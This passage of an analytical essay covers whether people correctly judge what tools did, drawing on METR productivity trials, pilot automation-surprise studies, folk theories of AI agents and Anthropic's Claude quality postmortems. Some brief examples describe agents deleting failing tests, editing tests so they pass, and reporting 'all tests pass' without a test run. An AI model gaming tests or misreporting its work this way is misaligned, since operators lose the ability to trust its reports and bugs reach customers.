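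The developers misjudged the difference AI made, but they weren't bad at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long jobs from short ones. The trial's main measure was the time developers said they had spent on each task, and the result held up under other measures.

Suppose a task would take a developer 100 minutes alone but takes 119 with AI. If the developer believes that AI cut the time by 20%, they must be imagining that the task would have taken about 149 minutes alone. They never observed that figure, so they can be wrong about it even if they remember everything that happened correctly. It is less clear why people imagine too large a figure. Screen recordings showed developers spending less of their time writing code and searching for information when AI was allowed, and more of it prompting,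 waiting, reviewing and sitting idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, but that is a guess.

The trial's measurement of how AI affects programmers' speed is now out of date. It covered tools from February to June 2025 and people who knew their code unusually well, and the researchers found evidence that this familiarity contributed to the slowdown. They warned against generalising from the trial. The finding about judgement may last longer, because people using a better agent still can't see how long the job would have taken without it.

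### Why the follow-up trial leaves the size open

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. In the table, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
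| From August 2025, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable because of which developers and tasks were included. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken,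 so even the time actually spent with AI became less certain.

METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, because the missing tasks are those where developers expect AI to help most. This is plausible, and METR's conversations with the developers support it. But it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave reason to doubt their judgement of AI's effect. Both trials are therefore weak evidence about how much current agents help. METR has been considering other designs, including shorter, more intensive trials and trials in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

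### A comparison nobody observed

Even timing the work would not fully settle a claim like "It saved me a day", because it is unclear which work to time. People with AI tools do different work from people without them, and METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows that, as a result, there are several correct answers to how much time a tool saved.

METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes documents and makes code changes, each taking an hour. Before AI she does four of each. AI then halves the time for a code change and does nothing for documents, so she now writes four documents and makes eight changes. There are at least three ways to say how much it helped:

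- Her old work, four of each, used to take eight hours and would now take six. The gain is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33x.
- Her new work takes eight hours and would once have taken 12. The gain is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5x.
- The value of her work lies somewhere between. If value is the square root of documents times changes, it has risen from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 1.41x.

The answers differ more as the tool gets better at particular tasks. In a second example, AI makes code changes five times faster, and the three gains are 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. An engineer who reports 3x and a manager who sees 1.67x could both be right, although the manager will probably care more about value. The ordering assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly, but METR warns that in practice people act on the speed-up they believe they are getting.

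The gap is widest for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". A dashboard that took an hour with an agent and would have taken a week by hand seems to save almost a week, even if nobody would have built it by hand.

METR (2026) estimated how much time seven of its own technical staff saved by using Claude Code, based on 5,305 of their transcripts from January 2026. The researcher estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person had typed something, and asked a language model how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. Nobody had timed the work without AI, and the only check on the language model was a set of 34 human estimates, most of them by staff judging their own transcripts.

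When several METR staff estimated their own time savings at the end of the day, all their estimates were lower than the figure from the transcripts. The researcher treats the transcript figures as a loose upper limit, partly because the language model tended to give longer times than people did and to count abandoned sessions as successes. METR's staff know their organisation's research better than most people do, so their caution may not be typical.

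Counting output avoids having to ask people, but it relies on a different assumption. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that a line of the new code is as good and as concise as a line of the old, which can't be determined from the line count.

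### Asking people anyway

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI had made their work and, in three differently worded questions, how much more valuable. One of these asked how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ran from 1.4x to 2x. From the engineer's example, we would expect the speed estimate to be higher if people answer that question by thinking of the work they do now.

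The sample was far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR paid around 70% of the participants. Respondents were fairly consistent across questions, but two questions that should have produced matching answers did not, and consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x. As METR notes, this agrees with what the developers in its first trial believed at about that time, but it doesn't agree with what the trial measured.

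METR's own employees reported lower gains in value than any other group. METR thinks the most likely explanation, by a slight margin, is that they knew of the first trial and corrected their answers towards the truth. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. If they did correct or overcorrect, some of the difference between groups reflects what people had read about AI rather than what it had done for them.

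METR also examined the seven people who answered 10x or higher on at least two value questions. Two had publicly visible work, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The last two gave too little detail to judge. Checking seven extreme answers reveals little about the typical one. METR does not consider the medians implausible, but it thinks people might have given smaller numbers if they had thought for longer.

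METR still defends surveys as a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. They are cheap, cover many kinds of work and are easy to run inside AI companies. They can also answer questions that other methods can't, such as where people find AI most useful. The alternatives have weaknesses too. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, often overstate how well AI does real work, and usage data cover only the tasks people chose to give AI. Randomised trials become more expensive as people lose more by working without AI.

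These are good reasons to ask people, especially about things they know from experience. A worker can say which jobs they now give to an agent, or which they would never have started without one. It is harder for them to say how many times more valuable the tool made their month, even if they remember the month perfectly. METR suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, who might give less biased answers. But a manager who hasn't timed the work either may have little to go on beyond what the staff report.

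## Automation surprise: how well pilots explain what their aircraft did

The third premise in the argument for believing operators is that they can explain what the tool did. Researchers have tested that ability longest in aviation. Airline pilots should do well because they train on the automation before they use it and regularly afterwards. Engineers have also documented how the automation works, so researchers can compare a pilot's explanation with the correct one.

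### "What is it doing now?"

In the 1980s airlines began to fly the Boeing 757, whose flight management computer can guide the aircraft along a programmed route from shortly after take-off until it has landed. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a report to NASA, describes a three-year study of 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight.

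Earl Wiener observed crews in the cockpit and found that they asked "What is it doing now?", why it was doing that, how they had got into the situation and what the automation would do next. Barshi, Degani and colleagues report in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pilots still ask questions like these. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) added remarks from their own studies to Wiener's list, including "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines which target the automation follows, such as a compass heading or an altitude. Woods and Sarter had already written a 1997 handbook chapter with Charles Billings called "Automation Surprises", and the term remained in use.

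An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator didn't expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. In Woods and Sarter's description, the crew first form a wrong idea of what the automation is set up to do. They usually discover the mistake from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for instance when it flies past the point where it should have started its descent. By then they may have little time to recover.

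An autopilot that works as designed can surprise a crew that expected something else, and a malfunction causes no surprise if the crew already know about it. Mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode is active, often leads to a surprise, but it can go unnoticed for a whole flight if the aircraft happens to do what the crew wanted. Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a bang, whereas a pilot wondering why the aircraft hasn't begun its descent may be surprised but calm. Usage varies, and Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe's *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises* treats mode confusion and automation surprise as names for the same class of problem.

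A malfunction, a startling event and an automation surprise can occur together, as they did in the Lion Air flight 610 accident in October 2018. As the plane, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off, a faulty sensor on its left side triggered the stall warning, a loud, continuous shaking of the captain's control column, which is the kind of thing that startles people. Later MCAS, a program the crew did not know existed, used the same false readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down. These movements were an automation surprise that the crew had no means of explaining.

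### How often pilots are surprised

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. For the median pilot in the survey, who flew 28 flights a month, that would be roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed. They estimated that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods longer than eight hours.

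These figures are themselves operators' accounts, since the questionnaire asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" People probably forget minor surprises sooner than alarming ones, which would make the yearly count too low and the share with consequences too high. But the pilots were volunteers, and those who had a surprise to report may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the count.

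Surprised pilots may also be able to explain what happened. One pilot said that programming a new approach while already flying one can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of the approach, but that the reason was clear and the surprise lasted only a fraction of a second. Finding out how often pilots' explanations are right requires checking them.

### Marking pilots' explanations

Mauro and colleagues gave 202 airline pilots a questionnaire describing events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. They asked the pilots to list as many possible causes as they could, and 178 of the replies were usable. All 178 pilots answered the take-off question. Half also answered the questions on the localizer and vertical navigation, and the other half answered those on altitude capture and the runway change. The table shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable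 and the share who gave no acceptable explanation. The rest gave both acceptable and unacceptable explanations.

| Scenario | What happened | Why | All acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer | The aircraft flew through the radio beam that lines it up with the runway, then tried to rejoin it from the other side | It met the beam too sharply, too fast or too close in for the autopilot to turn in time | 83.1% | 9.0% |
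| Altitude capture | The aircraft kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | The automation had already begun to capture the old altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Take-off | The aircraft flew straight ahead although the pilot had selected a turn away from a hill | The automation does not turn until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48.3% | 32.0% |
| Runway change | The aircraft kept its heading after the pilot entered a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29.2% | 58.4% |
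| Vertical navigation | The aircraft missed the altitudes required at points on its descent | Its position, height and speed made them impossible to meet | 21.3% | 60.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but those numbers match the counts of pilots in its table, where 86 of 178 pilots explained the take-off.

In the altitude-capture scenario, air traffic control clears a flight to 10,000 feet, and the pilot sets 10,000 in the altitude window. As the aircraft climbs through 9,300 feet, "ACQ", for "acquire", starts to flash on the pilot's display because the automation has begun to capture 10,000 feet. Just then, the controller changes the clearance to 9,000 feet, which the aircraft has already passed. The pilot sets 9,000, but the aircraft keeps climbing without leveling off.

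A pilot flying by hand would have lowered the nose. The automation did not respond because it had switched to altitude capture, a mode in which it does not act on further inputs. The invented answers below show how the researchers' marking scheme would apply.

| Possible answer | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It had gone into altitude capture, so it didn't take the new altitude and kept climbing" | Complete | Gives the cause and how it produced the climb |
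| "Altitude capture" | Correct | Gives the cause only |
| "Disconnect the autopilot and level off by hand" | Solution | Gives a remedy but no cause |
| "The pilot forgot to set the new altitude" | Non-answer | Contradicts the scenario |
| "A headwind kept it climbing" | Wrong | Gives an implausible cause |

Answers graded either complete or correct counted as acceptable, so a two-word answer could be enough. The marking was otherwise strict. Pilots who wrote only the remedy got no credit, though the remedy matters more in flight, and blank answers counted as wrong. So not all of the 41.6% who gave no acceptable explanation held a false belief about the automation. Mauro and colleagues' own explanation is also incomplete, because it explains why the aircraft ignored 9,000 feet but not why it climbed through 10,000.

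The pilots answered on paper, without instruments, and some of the scenarios may not have applied to the aircraft they flew. In a cockpit they would have had more information but less time. The questionnaire is still a fair comparison for judging operators' accounts, because people usually explain what a tool did when they are no longer in front of it.

### What made an event hard to explain

The localizer scenario is the most like flying by hand. A pilot who meets the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it, so it is easy to see why the autopilot did. The take-off and altitude-capture scenarios have no equivalent in manual flying. A pilot flying by hand doesn't have to wait for a certain height before turning, and in most aircraft the crew can neither see nor change the height the automation waits for. The height at which altitude capture begins varies from flight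 to flight with the aircraft's energy, and not every aircraft indicates it.

The runway change and vertical navigation depend on data inside the flight management computer that pilots cannot easily see. Approach procedures are usually tied to a particular runway, so changing the runway can break the programmed route, and the computer may then continue on the last good heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, the route stays intact. The same action therefore works on some days and not on others, for no reason visible in the cockpit.

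Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots understand automation less well as it becomes more complex. Five scenarios are too few to establish that, especially as the researchers ranked the scenarios' complexity when interpreting the results. Hidden data may matter more than unfamiliarity. Pilots explained the vertical navigation event worst, even though a pilot descending by hand can also be too high and too fast to reach an altitude in time.

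### Experience and confidence

Pilots' years of flying, flight hours and recent flying did not predict how well they explained the events, and neither did where they had learned about automation. Captains did no better than first officers, although they averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers averaged 2,080. Pilots with more automation experience gave slightly worse answers, though this could have been chance (p = 0.07).

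Only eight pilots said they knew little about automation. Captains rated the flight management system as more understandable than first officers did, but they were no better at explaining it. Pilots who considered the system predictable explained it better overall, and those who considered it complex explained vertical navigation better. In this sample, believing the system was predictable was a better sign of good explanations than long experience was, though the study can't show whether that belief helped pilots find explanations or came from already knowing them.

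In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward found that pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported less surprise at the automation and were less likely to say that there were modes they didn't understand. In 1998 they repeated part of Wiener's survey with Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline and received 562 usable replies. On average the pilots still agreed that things about the automation surprised them, though slightly less than Wiener's pilots had a decade earlier.

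The two studies suggest that pilots learn from experience what to expect from the automation, but not why it happens. After seeing an aircraft fail to respond to a new altitude setting a few times, a pilot will stop being surprised, even without learning about altitude capture. This is an inference, because the studies had different samples and questions, but Hutchins and colleagues found something similar in their own data. One pattern of answers combined misunderstanding the modes with finding that automation helped the pilot stay ahead of the aircraft. The researchers linked this pattern to hearing pilots sometimes call the automation "magic".

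A developer who has used an agent every day for a year may likewise be good at predicting what it will do next but poor at explaining what it did yesterday.

### Careless pilots or a mistaken picture

De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare two explanations of why surprises happen. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the cause is individual error. Pilots who trust the automation too much stop checking it, and they grow more careless as long as nothing contradicts their trust. In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's model, surprise is part of sensemaking, the continuous effort to fit what one sees to one's current understanding. On this view, a surprise happens when pilots realise that what they see no longer fits their understanding and they have to revise it.

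| Question | Individual error predicts | Sensemaking predicts | Pilots' answers about their latest surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall afterwards? | Yes, perhaps considerably after one event | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a fall of 4 or more on a six-point scale |
| Who noticed? | An alarm or the other pilot | The pilot, without needing a prompt | 89% the pilot answering, 7% an alarm, 5% the other pilot |
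| What caused it? | Too much trust or poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | 63% named a malfunction, 24% a wrong input and 19% a lack of knowledge |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data favour sensemaking on all three questions. The answers about trust fit that conclusion best, but they rely on pilots' memory of how much they had trusted the system before.

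The pilots' answers about who noticed the surprise are less convincing. Airliners have two pilots, so each time one points out a surprise to the other, one should remember noticing it and the other should remember being told. Across many crews, the two answers should be about equally common, except when both pilots notice at once. Instead, 89% said they had noticed it themselves and 5% said a colleague had. De Boer and Dekker call it slightly far-fetched that pilots might credit themselves to protect their self-esteem, but the imbalance makes this explanation worth taking seriously. Pilots may also remember their own discoveries better.

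When pilots gave "system malfunction" as a cause, the researchers took it to mean that the pilot had not understood the system, because modern aircraft are very reliable. They note that "malfunction" could mean that the system was broken, that it followed logic the designers had got wrong, or that it worked as designed and the pilot had expected something else. They think the last is the most common because aircraft have to pass strict certification. But certified aircraft can have design problems too, as the 737 MAX did.

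Unless "malfunction" is read that way, the figures barely distinguish between the two models. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots named too much trust 12% of the time, but that is a share of all 315 causes the pilots listed. Pilots mentioned it 38 times across the 180 surprises, or 21%, which is about the same as the 19% for lack of knowledge if that figure is also a share of surprises.

The survey can't show whether the researchers are right about malfunctions, because nobody checked the events against maintenance or flight records. If they are right, many pilots gave a wrong or at least misleading cause for an event they had witnessed, remembered and chosen to describe. Otherwise, the survey offers little support for sensemaking on the question of causes.

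How to treat an operator's explanation also depends on which model of automation surprise is right. If surprises come from carelessness, an attentive operator should be able to explain them. But if they come from a mistaken understanding, the operator builds the explanation afterwards from what they already know, and paying attention won't supply the missing knowledge, just as it would not have let the Lion Air crew name MCAS.

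### What carries over to AI tools

Mauro and colleagues could mark the pilots' answers right or wrong because an autoflight system follows fixed logic that engineers have documented. Hutchins and colleagues note, however, that the diagrams of this logic typically run to dozens of pages and are probably too complex for even their creators to understand easily. Language models have no such documentation. Developers can inspect every number inside a model, but they can't look up why an agent given a certain request and certain files rewrote the settings.

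The software around the model is closer to an autopilot because it has written rules about which commands need approval and which folders the agent may open. People can therefore often look up the answer to "Why did it stop and ask me?", and a researcher could test operators on such questions much as Mauro and colleagues tested pilots. For the model's own choices, repeat runs with and without a suspected cause could provide evidence for or against an explanation, but they would not establish the correct answer.

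Autoflight can also look random when it isn't. On the 737 MAX, pulling back on the control column normally stops the electric motor that is tilting the nose down, but it has no effect when MCAS is driving the motor. Barshi and colleagues point out that a pilot who can't tell which system is in control can't predict what pulling back will do, even though the designers can. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on things the operator may not see, such as an instruction in a file. But many AI tools pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different work when nothing else has changed. An operator who offers a reason for the difference may be explaining something that happened by chance.

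Pilots did best when the automation faced a problem they would have faced themselves. AI agents write plans and apologies in ordinary English, which encourages users to compare agents with themselves. The comparison sometimes helps. For example, a programmer who knows that many people have misread a date format may guess correctly why the agent got it wrong. But the resemblance can be superficial. Woods and Sarter quote a 1995 joke that an agent is a program whose interface is so obscure that users have to think of it as a quirky but powerful person. Users' folk theories about AI tools often start by treating the tool as a person too.

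Operators of AI tools can go back to the log, which pilots filling in a questionnaire can't do. But the three conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with surprises are mostly present. Agents act without a fresh command for each step, and users' mental models have gaps. The third condition is weak feedback about what the automation is doing. Agents produce plenty of feedback, but operators seldom read it. Since trained pilots failed on documented systems, most users of AI tools probably won't explain an agent's choices any better, though no study here has given both groups the same kind of test.

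Surprise also alerts operators only to unexpected behaviour. If a crew is wrong about the active mode but the aircraft does what they wanted, they will have nothing to describe. Even confidential reporting schemes can collect only what somebody noticed. The Dutch survey could not count such cases, and Mauro and colleagues chose their scenarios partly from surprises that pilots had reported.

Missed altitudes and late descents show up within minutes. But when an agent deletes a failing test, its operator sees every test pass, as hoped, and may not be surprised until the bug reaches a customer.

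## Folk theories: how users explain what AI tools do

People who use AI tools usually have no reference that explains what the tool did, unlike pilots using an autopilot. They therefore rely on folk theories, the informal explanations they piece together for themselves.

Suppose a developer finds that an agent stops following her early instructions once a session has run for several hours, so she repeats them every so often. Her expectation that the agent will drop them is part of her mental model, the working picture she uses to predict what it will do, and she may never put it into words. When she tells a colleague that the agent "gets tired", she is offering a folk theory. An engineer who had tested the software might say instead that the session had exceeded the amount of text the model can take in at once, so the software had cut the earliest messages. This is an expert explanation because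 it is based on testing, though it can still be wrong, and a user's folk theory can be right.

Repeating instructions makes sense whether the agent is tired or the session is too long, so its success doesn't show the user which explanation is correct. If the agent were tired, a break might also help, but if the session is too long, she needs to start a new one.

### From news feeds to chatbots

The term "folk theory" came into research on software through studies of social media. In 2016 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published interviews with 40 Facebook users about how the site chose which posts to show them, and identified ten folk theories. When the researchers gave users visible hints of what the algorithm was doing, the users quickly developed theories and made plans that depended on them. A year later Michael DeVito and colleagues analysed 102,827 tweets from a protest against rumours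 that Twitter would start ordering its timeline by algorithm. The protesters already had theories about the new system, so people can form theories about a system they haven't used. In 2018 DeVito and other colleagues interviewed 28 people and found that they drew on many kinds of sources, and that their theories were more complex and changeable than earlier research had assumed.

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) used focus groups to study laypeople's theories about generative chatbots such as ChatGPT. The theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, how it produces answers, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. Participants formed these theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning", interpreting their own experiences with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the tools.

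Any of these sources can mislead. Someone who takes "learning" in its everyday sense might conclude that a chatbot learns from each correction, and then blame it for carelessness when it repeats the mistake in a new conversation. Focus groups can show which theories exist and where they come from, but are not good for measuring how common each theory is, partly because participants hear one another's ideas. The discussions were also about chatbots in general, whereas an operator usually has to explain a specific action by a tool.

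### What novices made of a stalled agent

For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people, most of them frequent chatbot users, use AI agents for the first time. The agents were Manus and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the interviewer periodically asked what they thought was happening, which is close to collecting users' accounts during the task itself.

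The researchers chose simple tasks, and participants generally completed them. But 14 of the 31 met at least one operational error, such as a website's bot defences blocking the agent. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people did not realise that anything had failed. Many attributed the lack of progress to websites being incompatible with Operator, security settings on their own computers, or their own mistakes. One said "that could just be my own ignorance of the platform it was using".

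Shome and colleagues call these causes arbitrary, which is a little harsh on the people who blamed the websites. A site that blocks bots is, in a sense, incompatible with an agent. The researchers say only that bot protection may be why Operator kept failing to connect to slide-making sites.

Some misunderstandings affected what people thought they had seen. Operator repeatedly asked users to "take over" so that they could sign in to Google Slides, but some thought they were being asked to make the slides. One complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". This participant was watching closely and had no reason not to be candid. But if they had reported that the agent refused to do the work, they would have been wrong about what happened as well as why.

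Another participant noticed how many progress reports the agent gave and wondered whether hiding them would make it faster. The researchers count this as a folk model, though it's a reasonable idea. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News in 2026, under the name bcherny, that hiding Claude's reasoning from users did reduce delays, because the software no longer needed summaries of it. The participant was using a different product and may have been wrong about it, but couldn't have checked from what was on the screen.

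### Panic, lies and other motives

The developer who said that the agent rewrote the settings "because it got confused" was describing it in mental terms, as people do when they say that a tool panicked, lied or wanted to please them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining a complex system. The physical stance explains the edit by the mechanism, in which the model's calculations, given the text it had, made that edit the most likely next step. The design stance explains it by what the agent was built to do, which was to keep working until the tests pass, and the edit made them pass. The intentional stance explains it by saying that the agent wanted the tests to pass.

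Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities such as remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The effect held when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned.

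These shifts are modest. Even the companion group gave low ratings for emotions, and it did not trust the models more. Trust in the models' answers was highest among people who had watched the tool video. Still, a video of under five minutes changed what people believed about the tool, without any new experience of it. An operator who says that an agent "wanted" something may therefore be repeating how other people talk about AI. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings, but there is no agreed answer key for checking whether the ratings became more accurate.

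Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and found the same effect on beliefs. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. Mechanical descriptions may therefore help people stay alert to errors, at least when the errors are visible in the answer itself.

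There are good reasons to distrust an operator's account when it gives the tool a motive. "It panicked" sounds like a complete explanation, so the operator may not check the file of standing instructions. It also suggests that the agent will behave as a person would. A colleague who panicked will probably calm down and be more careful, but an agent with the same files and the same request may well do the same thing tomorrow. The word may also have come from the agent. An agent asked why it deleted a folder can write "I panicked", and an operator who repeats this is relaying the agent's claim about its own internal state.

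Users who say an AI tool "lied" imply that it knew what it said was false. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, define human deception as intentionally making someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, to achieve some other goal. They argue that chatbots like ChatGPT can't do this, but they did not set out to test it. They studied "banal" deception, in which people come to believe something false because of how a technology presents it, without the technology intending to deceive them.

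Researchers surveyed 220 people about deceptive behaviour by ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. The most common kinds reported were over-simplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%), neither of which is a lie in the ordinary sense. The researchers supplied the categories, so the survey can't show that people would have called an outdated answer deceptive unprompted. But if "deceptive" can cover such answers, a colleague who hears "it deceived me" should ask what the tool wrote. If an agent wrote "all tests pass" and the log shows a failed test run just before, "it lied" is at least arguable. If the log shows no test run, the agent made a claim without evidence, which is a different fault.

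The defence of this language is that it's short and often predicts well, which is why Dennett thought the intentional stance worth taking. Telling a colleague "It wants the tests to pass" warns them that an agent unable to fix the code may edit the tests instead. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes treating AI like a person as a coping strategy that may work surprisingly well much of the time, but that can lead users to miss the differences between AI systems.

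Users also make short predictions about AI tools without attributing motives to them. In the replies to Cherny's post, one user described software that monitors an agent's visible reasoning and interrupts whenever the word "pragmatic" appears, because in their experience the pragmatic fix is always wrong. It also interrupts when the agent blames a "pre-existing issue", which the user said was never true. This second rule was crude but specific enough for another user to offer a counterexample, saying Claude had found problems in his projects that really were there before.

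Anyone can check the explanation "It wants the tests to pass" by giving the agent a task with tests that can't pass and seeing what it does. "It panicked" usually comes after the event and would fit almost anything the agent had done. So explanations that give the agent a motive are a problem mainly when they don't predict what it will do.

### When users said Claude had got worse

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (I Like Kill Nerds, 2025) listed "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". Some users accused Anthropic of degrading the models deliberately, and Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company's 8 September notice responded directly to such accusations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent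 issues* (2025), published on 17 September, confirmed that there had been faults.

| Fault | When | What went wrong | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August, with a fix starting on 4 September | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Answers in English sometimes included Thai or Chinese characters, and code included obvious errors | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
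| Faulty word selection | Late August to 12 September | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The users had noticed a real problem before Anthropic's own tests detected it. The company says its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The growing number and persistence of complaints led Anthropic to investigate.

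The reports were confusing because some people had serious trouble while others had none. Misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If every session had 20 messages and each message had an independent 16% chance of being misrouted, 97% of sessions would include at least one misrouted message, and a typical session would have about three. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a conversation tended to stay with the server it had reached. If it always did, 16% of sessions would be misrouted from start to finish and the rest would be normal. A user who said Claude had become useless and a user who said it was fine could both be describing their own week accurately.

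Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The faults it describes are specific, and their dates fit the complaints. Anthropic also reproduced one fault separately and passed it to the engineers who had developed the faulty operation. But only Anthropic has the full records, so outsiders cannot check its denial, and the company has a commercial interest in the answer. The theory that Anthropic deliberately reduced quality lacks evidence but has not been disproved.

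The theory was also partly right. Misrouting became much worse on 29 August because of a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests across its servers. Users who suspected that Claude's quality was related to how Anthropic handled traffic were looking at the right part of the system, but they mistook an accident for a policy. More careful experiments would not have helped them much. The word-selection fault depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

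The postmortem does not confirm every complaint either. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one misrouted message, so some of those who complained may have encountered one of the other faults or just the tool's normal variation. Nobody has published a comparison of individual complaints with the servers that handled those users' requests.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

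Early the next year, users complained again, this time about Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that the AMD director, Laurenzo, said Claude had done better in January and now ignored instructions and suggested incorrect fixes. Laurenzo was not relying on memory alone, having analysed over 6,800 recorded sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, the analysis showed that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The analysis also linked the decline to a change in February, after which Claude Code hid the model's reasoning from users.

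Cherny replied that this change affected only the display. Claude was still reasoning, but the transcripts stored on users' computers no longer included it. The operator was right to check the log but, on Cherny's account, inferred the wrong cause from the missing reasoning. He pointed instead to a February change that let the model decide how long to think, and to a lower default level of effort from early March.

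On 23 April the company gave a fuller explanation in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which blames three changes.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
| A bug kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
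| A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | One of Anthropic's tests showed a 3% drop |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so on each turn the model has a record of why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every turn from then on. "Forgetful" described this fault almost literally, although human terms like it can mislead operators. A user who took a long break because they thought Claude was tired would have returned to worse performance, since resuming an idle session triggered the bug.

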